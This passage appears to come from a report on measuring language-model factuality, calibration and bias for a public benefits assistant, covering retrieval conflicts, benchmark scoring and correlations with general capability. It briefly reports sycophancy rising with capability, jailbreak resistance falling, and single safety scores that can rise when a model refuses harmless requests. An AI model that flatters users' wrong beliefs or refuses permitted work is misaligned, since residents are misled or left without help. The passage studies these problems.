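Instructions had a larger effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 100% of the time under the first instruction and 6.1% under the second. All five models followed the document when told to, but they differed in how well they ignored it. Under the second instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 7.6% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

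Telling a model to trust its own knowledge leads it to keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62.0% of the 450 questions correctly, so it would have kept a wrong answer on many of the others.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, measured errors in both directions with longer passages. They asked each model a question in several ways to find out which answer it consistently gave. They then showed it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and an absurd one was a dance party.

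When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with passages that agreed with it, 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible ones. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with it. The model therefore failed at times both to ignore a passage and to rely on one when instructed. These scores measure whether the model followed the instruction, because the source datasets contain questions with more than one acceptable answer.

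GPT-5.2's 33.7% looks much worse than GPT-5.5's 6.1% rate of false answers under a similar instruction, but the documents differed as well as the models. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from real text, which is probably more persuasive than Jeripity Venkata's bare sentences, each containing a randomly chosen name. One of those sentences named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

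Neither instruction would solve the office's problem, because each always favours one source. The assistant should follow a leaflet that reports a new limit and question one that contains a typing error. A fairer version of the updating test would mix genuine updates with errors and give the model the clues a caseworker would use, such as the document's date and issuer. If half the passages were genuine updates, a model that always copied the passage would score 50%.

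When the sources don't show which answer is right, the assistant should report the disagreement. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving the model two conflicting passages and checking whether it recognised both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd.

### What retrieval adds and what bad documents cost

In practice, software usually chooses the documents through retrieval, which means searching a collection for passages related to the question and adding them to the prompt. Si and colleagues used a search model called Contriever to fetch ten Wikipedia passages for each question. They left the sixteen demonstrations as plain questions and answers because passages for those would have taken up too much of the prompt.

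| Questions | GPT-3 from memory | With ten passages | Answer present in the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.6% | 44.2% | 70.5% |
| TriviaQA | 73.6% | 76.0% | 75.1% |
| SQuAD | 20.2% | 34.0% | 57.7% |

Retrieval improved GPT-3's results on all three datasets. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, GPT-3 scored slightly below DPR-BERT, the smaller supervised system, without retrieval but above it with retrieval. The gain was largest on SQuAD, possibly because its answers are phrases taken directly from Wikipedia.

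On Natural Questions, the passages in the prompt contained the answer 70.5% of the time, but GPT-3's response was scored as correct only 44.2% of the time. So for at least 26% of the questions, GPT-3 had the answer in its prompt and was still marked wrong. Some of these responses may have been correct but worded differently, because the scoring required an exact match.

These results don't show whether retrieval keeps answers up to date, because the datasets consist of established questions and Si and colleagues did not select facts that had changed since GPT-3's training. The updating test suggests that GPT-3 would adopt a new fact if retrieval found it, but it would probably adopt an old fact from an outdated page just as readily.

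In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured the benefit of correct documents and the harm from false ones. They turned MMLU's multiple-choice questions into short reference articles containing the answer, had a language model write faulty versions, and tested five models on 700 questions. The "false documents" column below averages three versions of an article that supports a wrong answer.

| Model | No documents | Correct documents | False documents | Break-even share |
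|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of questions with false documents at which retrieval stops being worthwhile. If that share is x, accuracy with retrieval is correct × (1 − x) + false × x, where "correct" and "false" are the accuracies with each kind of document. Retrieval beats memory alone when

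x < (correct − memory) ÷ (correct − false)

For Qwen3-32B, this is 16.9 ÷ 70.1, or about 24%. The break-even share can be high because false documents lower a model's accuracy only slightly, as with Claude Opus 4.6. It can also be high because the model answers few questions correctly without documents. This is the case for Llama 3.1 8B, which usually does better with documents even though false ones lower its accuracy a great deal.

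With correct documents, all five models score between 98.6% and 100%, so an office that tested only with such documents would see almost no difference between them. Accuracy without documents is also a poor guide to how well a model handles false ones. Qwen3-32B scores 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but 45 points lower when the documents are false.

The break-even shares are too high for ordinary use, because each correct article was written around the test question and contained its answer. If correct passages instead raised accuracy from 40.6% to 44.2%, as they did for GPT-3 on Natural Questions, and false ones lowered it to 10%, the break-even share would be 3.6 ÷ 34.2, or about 11%.

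Other faults did less damage. Irrelevant filler lowered average accuracy by at most 5 points, and typing errors in numbers left every model above 87%. The result for typing errors would not apply to the benefits office, because Yang and colleagues' errors left the label of the correct option intact, whereas a wrong digit in an income limit makes the answer itself wrong.

### Questions that need two facts

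A question can also require several facts in sequence. To answer "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?", a model has to identify Jørn Utzon and then recall that he was born in Copenhagen. Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on HotpotQA questions that other researchers had split into two sub-questions.

With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-3 answered 18.0% of the full questions correctly. When the sub-questions were asked separately, it answered 40.1% of the first ones and 43.3% of the second ones correctly. If success on the two parts were independent, it would get both right 17.4% of the time, close to the observed 18.0%.

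Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the demonstrations include written reasoning steps, raised accuracy on the full questions to 25.2%. Adding a human-written first sub-question raised it to 30.0%, and also adding the answer to that sub-question raised it to 44.3%.

Si and colleagues present the last result, 44.3%, as evidence that GPT-3 can adapt its reasoning to human guidance. It also reflects the facts the human supplied. Once the prompt names the architect, GPT-3 only has to find the birthplace, and its score is almost the same as the 43.3% it achieved on the second sub-questions alone. The 30.0% is better evidence that GPT-3 can use guidance, because the human supplied a question but no facts. Even so, someone had to break down each question by hand, which an office could not do for every message.

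### Scoring short answers

Current tests of memory use short questions with one answer and grade each reply as correct, wrong or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 1,000 such questions built from SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. A typical question asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Models have to answer without search tools, because with search they score nearly 100%.

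The main score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two percentages:

F1 = 2 × C × A ÷ (C + A)

C is the share of all questions answered correctly, and A is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o attempted 97.0% of the questions and answered 34.4% of all questions correctly, for an F1 score of 34.9. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, for an F1 score of 28.3. GPT-4o ranks higher, but it gave wrong answers to 62.6% of all questions, compared with 16.3% for Claude Opus 4, so the benefits office might well prefer Claude Opus 4.

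AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. Its index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so abstaining neither gains nor loses points, whereas a plain accuracy score encourages guessing. The newsletter writer karozieminski explains that its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions.

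In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with an index of 33, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. Together, these scores and the hallucination rates that karozieminski quotes give the approximate share of each kind of reply.

| Model | Index | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 50% | 55% | 22% | 22% |
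| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 36% | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 86% | 57% | 37% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the test at the time, but it ranked third because it almost never declined to answer. Its hallucination rate of 86% corresponds to wrong answers on about 37% of the questions.

Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra later led with 44, and the newest leaders are Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

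Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions answered correctly, about 22% answered incorrectly and 10% abstained. Gemini 4 Carbon is outside the top three for accuracy, where third place is 66%, so it answered at most about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It leads because it makes fewer errors, even though it gets fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports 70.2% correct on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, according to a guide by hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The card also includes a harder test in twelve languages, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1% of that test and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about a third correct. A model may therefore fail to recall a fact it learned in English when someone asks in Vietnamese.

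Reasoning more before answering doesn't reliably help models recall facts. Wang and colleagues cite studies up to June 2025 in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and were worse at declining unanswerable questions. Those studies predate all the current leading models.

### Errors in the answer keys

A factuality score also depends on whether the test's own answers are true. Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA contained wrong and ambiguous answers, along with many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Removing duplicates and balancing the topics left 1,218 questions. They then checked the answers against several sources and dropped another 145 questions because the sources disagreed or the question was ambiguous.

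Some answers in the original key were right but too precise. The key listed 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, so a model that answered 2,111,532 was marked wrong. Haas and colleagues replaced such figures with acceptable ranges.

Over these two steps, the F1 score of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4 with no change to the model. This 4.4-point rise is larger than its 3.3-point lead over GPT-5 on the finished test (55.6 against 52.3). Small differences between models on an uncorrected test may therefore reflect errors in the answer key.

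The cleaned test has its own biases. To keep it difficult, Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 points lower. They also removed 809 questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages, so the test may understate how often models get facts from those sites wrong.

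### Long answers and answers from documents

A letter explaining a benefits decision can be partly true, so a single mark of right or wrong doesn't suit it. Researchers instead split a long answer into separate claims and check each one against a reference source or search results. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example. The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports:

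factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims checked

A letter with 19 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 95%, even if the false claim is the deadline for an appeal. Longer letters are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being true, a letter with 20 claims has only a 54% chance of being entirely true. Precision also doesn't measure omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing a few safe sentences and leaving out the deadline.

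Grounding tests measure whether a model's output is faithful to a given document. The model summarises the document or answers questions from it, and testers count the claims that the document does not support. A faithful summary gets full marks even if the document is false, because the tests do not check the document's accuracy.

Models rank differently on grounding and on memory. The software company CodingFleet quotes results from a summarising test by Vectara in which GPT-5.5 made unsupported claims in 9.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.0%, the reverse of their order on AA-Omniscience. The difference is small and the source is a vendor's blog, but *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which covers a broader set of skills, also shows that the gap between two models can be much larger on memory than on grounding. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*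 reports that when the leaderboard launched, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory, far below GPT-5's 55.8%, but was much closer on grounding (62.1% against 69.6%) and with web search (73.2% against 77.7%). Memory scores are therefore of little use to an office that supplies its own documents.

Language models mark many of these tests, and their own knowledge can distort the marking. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage claimed that people could treat toothache at home with motor oil. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the expected answer was yes. The tested model answered in line with the passage, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. On 50 answers, agreement between GPT-4o and a human marker was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while agreement between two human markers was 0.90.

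High scores on the memory tests are also weak evidence that a model is up to date. The memory part of FACTS covers only facts that do not change, such as the capital of France, or facts tied to a stated date, such as who was the US president in 1995. This keeps the answer key valid for years, but it excludes facts like the current income limit. Haas and colleagues point to separate benchmarks, including RealTime QA, that test whether a model can find recent information with search tools. None of these would cover a county's own rules. The office would have to write new questions each time a rule changed, and check whether the assistant gives the new answer while old copies of the leaflet are still in its collection.

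## Whether the facets measure something other than general capability

More capable language models tend to do better on almost every test, including many tests of reliability. If a model's factuality score can be predicted from its results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, someone choosing between models learns little by also measuring factuality. Similarly, if scores on two facets rise and fall together across models, the facets may be the same property. Researchers can look for both patterns by comparing the scores of many models.

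In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared a wide range of safety benchmarks with general capability in this way. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, who contributed the idea for the study, was also the first author of the safety agenda that Si and colleagues used to justify the four facets.

### Reducing capability to one number

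The main analysis covers 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Ren and colleagues calculated a capability score for each:

1. They collected the models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, school mathematics problems and tests of everyday reasoning.
2. They standardised each benchmark by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.
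3. They found the first principal component, which is the set of weights that makes the weighted sum of the standardised scores vary as much as possible between models.
4. They used that weighted sum as the capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The capability score ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model. It accounts for 70.8% of the variance across the twelve benchmarks, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others.

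They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings. With no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on factuality. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. If the same models rank 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 on a bias test, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation with capability is −0.3.

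The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation to general capability is therefore about as closely related to it as capability benchmarks are to one another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

### Correlations for the four facets

The table gives results for chat models. Ren and colleagues print correlations as percentages, so 0.812 appears as 81.2%. For calibration, they used accuracy on the same questions instead of the capability score.

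| Facet | Measurement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | ANLI, questions written to fool older models | 0.815 |
| Generalisation | AdvGLUE, altered questions | 0.655 |
| Generalisation | AdvGLUE++, stronger alterations | 0.458 |
| Social bias | BBQ, disambiguated questions | 0.768 |
| Social bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.373 |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval, decisions about people | 0.332 |
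| Calibration | Brier score on MMLU | 0.955 |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error on MMLU | 0.201 |
| Factuality | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.812 |
| Factuality | TruthfulQA, written answers, truthful | 0.328 |
| Factuality | TruthfulQA, written answers, truthful and informative | 0.729 |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.812 between capability and TruthfulQA scores means that the more capable of two models does better on TruthfulQA in about four pairs out of five. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, the more capable model does better in fewer than two pairs out of five.

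All three generalisation figures measure accuracy on difficult inputs. AdvGLUE's correlation with capability is slightly higher than the 0.617 for the original questions, so altering them did not make the test less dependent on capability. The generalisation gap might correlate less with capability, but that alone would not make it a better measure, since weak models can also have small gaps.

Ren and colleagues contrast these static tests with dynamic attacks, which search for an input that makes a model misbehave. For language models, these attacks are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chat model to carry out a harmful request. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability (−0.28 to −0.43), so more capable models tended to be slightly less resistant.

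This comparison also changes what is measured, because AdvGLUE counts correct answers and the jailbreak tests count refusals. Image classifiers allow a closer comparison. Ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.979 with accuracy on naturally confusing photographs and at −0.418 with accuracy on deliberately altered images. But the two tests used different sets of models, and most of those tested on altered images had been specially trained to resist attack.

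### How the choice of metric changes the answer

Correlations with capability often vary more within a facet than between facets. Calibration looks almost identical to accuracy under the Brier score but largely separate under the RMS error, because the Brier score includes a refinement term that the RMS error leaves out. On two other datasets, though, the RMS error was less separate, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.479 and 0.386.

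TruthfulQA's correlation with general capability depends on how the test scores evasive answers. The reply "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it says nothing false, so a weak model can score well by avoiding the question. When answers must also be informative, the correlation rises from 0.328 to 0.729.

The passages in BBQ's disambiguated questions contain the answer, so more capable models unsurprisingly do better on them. Parrish and colleagues included these questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues criticise developers for presenting high scores on them as evidence of safety.

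The correlation between bias and capability on ambiguous questions also changes with training. It was −0.373 among chat models but 0.308 among 27 base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. The correlation in one group of models may therefore reflect how developers trained that group more than it reflects bias in general. Anthropic's 2026 models have nearly perfect scores on these questions, so there is almost no variation to correlate with other measures.

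The same dependence on metrics appears in tests of agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on R-Judge, where a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they scored the same answers by accuracy on safe records alone.

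R-Judge's official metric is an F1 score for finding unsafe records. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of records that are unsafe, π, so its F1 score is 2π ÷ (1 + π). For R-Judge, π is 0.527 and the program's score is 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. A metric can therefore have little to do with capability and still measure safety poorly.

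Some properties close to factuality correlate negatively with capability. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to repeat the answer a user seems to prefer. In the *Safetywashing* analysis, avoiding sycophancy had a correlation of −0.668 with capability, so more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), human ratings for dishonesty under adversarial questioning correlated negatively with most standard benchmarks. A model may answer more factual questions correctly and still be more likely to agree with a resident who has the income limit wrong.

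### Accuracy, robustness and fairness in HELM

To find out whether facets are correlated, researchers have to measure several of them on the same models, preferably with the same questions. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) did this for 30 models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). In each of 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about news or summarising documents, they measured as many of seven properties as possible: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

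Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated in all of HELM's scenarios. HELM's robustness and fairness scores both measure a model's worst-case accuracy when the text is altered, with changes such as typing errors for robustness and rewriting in another dialect for fairness. A model that gets the original question wrong will usually get the altered versions wrong too, so both scores depend heavily on ordinary accuracy.

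HELM's "fairness" is closer to a measure of equal quality of service than to BBQ's test for stereotyped answers. Liang and colleagues measured bias in generated text separately and found it low and nearly constant across models in the core scenarios. With differences this small, it is hard to tell whether bias varies with accuracy.

Even when accuracy correlates strongly with the other measures, a buyer who checks only accuracy can miss important problems. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers altered the test to measure robustness. OPT, a model from Meta, best predicted a collection of tweets, but it needed about 40% more bits per byte of text for African American English than for White English, which means it predicted African American English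 less well.

In HELM, calibration had no consistent relationship with accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Because robustness and fairness closely followed accuracy, the more robust and fairer models were probably also worse calibrated on HellaSwag. These results give good reason to treat calibration as a separate facet, but less reason to do so for accuracy on altered inputs.

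### Whether tests of one facet agree with each other

A facet can be distinct from capability without being a single concept. Social scientists validate a measurement by checking that tests of the same concept agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different concepts agree less (discriminant validity).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 53 models. They used 48 of 56 benchmarks, dropping those that barely distinguished between models or had scoring problems. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often correlated weakly or even negatively with other tests of the same concept. Knowledge tests correlated with reasoning tests about as strongly as tests within each group correlated with one another. The knowledge tests included TruthfulQA, along with MMLU and a medical exam.

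Their result for BBQ casts doubt on its use as a measure of social bias. Ignoring whether correlations were positive or negative, BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). If a passage says only that Maria and John go to the gym, a model that names John as the strong one may be relying on a stereotype or may have reasoned badly.

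Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous and disambiguated questions, so the disambiguated half may explain much of this closeness to reasoning. They also used accuracy instead of BBQ's bias score, which takes the direction of errors into account. The closeness is still a practical problem, because they found that commercial developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for new models.

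A benchmark's scoring format can matter more to how it ranks models than the concept it tests. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to see which pairs ranked models most similarly. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When they classified formats only by whether another language model marked the answers, sharing a concept no longer helped to predict agreement.

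Differences in test format make it harder to show that the four facets are separate. Researchers often test social bias with multiple-choice questions, calibration with numerical confidence, and long factual answers with a language model as judge. Two facets could look unrelated partly because their tests use different formats. The drop from 0.812 for multiple-choice TruthfulQA to 0.328 for written answers could also be due to the change in format, along with the effect of evasive answers.

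Bias tests can agree only weakly with one another and still be good tests. Desai and colleagues compare the problem to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess a newborn by adding up five signs. The signs need not rise and fall together for the total to be useful. Social bias could be similar, since stereotyped answers, unequal decisions and unequal quality of service are different failures. If so, an office would need a separate test for each failure that matters to it.

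### Factor analysis of safety tests

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying properties, called factors, that could explain why some test scores are correlated. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, allowing for how difficult the questions were and how well they separated stronger models from weaker ones.

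One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness correlated at only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so how readily a model refuses harmful requests barely predicts how truthful it is. A single safety score would hide this difference. It could also rise when a model refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

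The factor names may be imprecise. TruthfulQA shares the truthfulness factor with Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and this suggests that the factor does not measure truthfulness alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also say they cannot clearly decide between two factors and three. The analysis includes no capability tests, so it cannot rule out that truthfulness closely tracks general knowledge, even if truthfulness is independent of refusal.

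Researchers can check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how far two scores still move together after removing what each shares with capability:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) ÷ √[(1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²)]

Here r_xy is the correlation between the two facets, and r_xc and r_yc are their correlations with capability. With r_xc = 0.655 for AdvGLUE and r_yc = 0.812 for TruthfulQA, a correlation of 0.53 between the two tests would give a partial correlation of about zero, so capability alone could explain it. A correlation of 0.75 would give a partial correlation of about 0.49, which would suggest that the tests share something besides capability.

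Wang and colleagues made this kind of adjustment in their study of agents, removing what a combined score on MMLU and a graduate-level science test could explain. Two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests still had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result shows how two tests can share something beyond general knowledge.

Doing the same calculation for all four facets would answer this section's question more directly than existing studies do. Ren and colleagues compare each safety benchmark with capability but not with the other safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues compare benchmarks with each other, but they have no category for calibration and did not remove the effect of general ability.

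### Why correlations across models are weak evidence

Twenty-six models is a small sample for estimating a correlation. Rough 95% intervals are 0.62 to 0.91 for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, −0.66 to 0.02 for ambiguous BBQ questions, and −0.20 to 0.55 for the RMS calibration error. The true uncertainty is larger because eight of the models belong to the Qwen 1.5 family and are not independent examples. The strong link between TruthfulQA and capability is fairly secure, but the data do not rule out a moderate link between RMS calibration error and accuracy.

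Wang and colleagues show that correlations across a small group of models can be misleading. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

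The models are also old. Ren and colleagues' strongest included Llama 3 70B, from 2024, and HELM's first results date from 2022. But Desai and colleagues found that their conclusions held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so the overlap between safety tests and capability is less likely to be specific to one generation.

A correlation across models also doesn't show what happens within one model. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested ten models in ten languages, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at 0.84 with a score for cultural sensitivity. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation fell to 0.23. Most of the original link therefore came from differences between models and between languages, and models that were unusually accurate in one language had only a weak tendency to be unusually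 sensitive there.

Experiments that alter a single model's prompt or training give better evidence that a facet can change separately from general capability. Si and colleagues sharply reduced GPT-3's WinoBias gap by using balanced demonstrations, without changing the model's weights. Damani and colleagues used a training reward that cut calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy.

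Ren and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on safety properties that will not improve simply because developers build larger models. A test that closely follows capability is of limited use for that purpose. A benefits office, by contrast, needs to know whether one particular assistant gives residents the right income limit often enough. Even a perfect correlation with MMLU would show only how the assistant ranks among other models, not how often its answers are true.

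## When a system should abstain: calibration and factuality together

When the benefits assistant is unsure whether a household qualifies for food support, it can answer anyway or say it doesn't know and refer the resident to a caseworker. Answering more often helps more residents but also misleads more of them. Calibrated confidence scores let the office choose which replies to hold back, but the office first has to decide how bad a wrong reply is compared with a referral.

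### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × λ

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when p > λ ÷ (1 + λ). To make the break-even probability equal to a chosen threshold t, the penalty has to be:

λ = t ÷ (1 − t)

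A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1 point, 0.8 needs 4 points and 0.9 needs 9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose writing such thresholds into the instructions of tests. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

The office can work out its own threshold from the harm errors do. If a correct reply saves a caseworker ten minutes and a wrong one takes forty minutes to fix, the penalty is 4 and the threshold is 0.8. The office could set a lower threshold for questions about opening hours than for questions about appeal deadlines, where a resident might lose months of support because of an error.

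In the earlier 100-answer example, 45 of the 60 answers given with 0.9 confidence were right, as were 20 of the 40 given with 0.5 confidence. The table shows the total score for two policies. Abstaining on every question always scores 0.

| Threshold | Penalty per error | Answer all 100 | Answer only the confident 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
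| 0.75 | 3 | −40 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −75 | −15 |

With no penalty for errors, answering everything scores 65 points, while releasing only the 60 confident answers scores 45. At a threshold of 0.6, the 20 errors among the less confident answers lose more points than the 20 correct ones gain, so it is better to release only the 60 confident answers.

At a threshold of 0.8, the assistant should abstain on everything, because even its confident answers are right only 75% of the time. But its confidence in them is 0.9, so it answers all 60 and loses 15 points. This overconfidence makes it lose points at any threshold between 0.75 and 0.9, and the loss approaches 90 points near the top of that range. Correcting the confidence score from 0.9 to 0.75 would prevent these losses.

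Underconfidence also lowers the score. If 28 of the 40 less confident answers had been right instead of 20, a system with a threshold of 0.6 would still have withheld them, although releasing them would have earned 28 − 12 × 1.5 = 10 points.

Calibration alone is not enough to make abstention useful. If the assistant used the constant confidence of 0.65 from the earlier comparison, it would have no calibration error, but at a threshold of 0.6 it would answer every question and score 12.5 instead of 22.5.

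### Facts that appear once in the training data

Abstention matters less if a model rarely produces false statements in the first place. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that learning to predict text leads a model to produce some falsehoods even if every training document is true. Their argument covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It rests on several simplifying assumptions:

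- The training documents are independent random samples from a body of language that does not change.
- Every document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones.
- The training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be. The main version of the result also assumes that they have the same expected frequency.

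Suppose 200,000 of a million training documents each contain a fact that appears in no other document. A standard statistical estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses the share of such documents as the chance that the next document contains a fact not seen before, which is about 20% here.

A model that matches the language well therefore has to give unseen statements a total probability of about 20%. It cannot tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. For a model trained on n documents, Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

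hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

If miscalibration is 0.02 and there is one true fact for every million possible falsehoods, the hallucination rate is at least 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 17%. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the share of facts seen once, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general.

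The bound does not explain every kind of false statement. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times in training data, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. They also exclude arithmetic, because a model can learn its rules. In the benefits office, the argument might apply to one branch's holiday hours, posted on a single web page, but not to an income limit that appears in hundreds of leaflets and news stories. The argument also does not cover outdated limits, because it assumes that the facts never change.

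### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in a different sense from the one used for confidence scores. They group statements that a model writes with the same probability, and compare that probability with the average frequency of those statements in the language. Ordinary calibration compares a model's confidence with how often its answers are right.

Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, and a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That confidence score is accurate, but a system that has to pick a date will still be wrong 364 times out of 365. A system that may abstain can use the score to do so, because 1/365 is below any ordinary threshold. Calibrated confidence therefore helps a system avoid false statements, while calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense forces a model to produce them.

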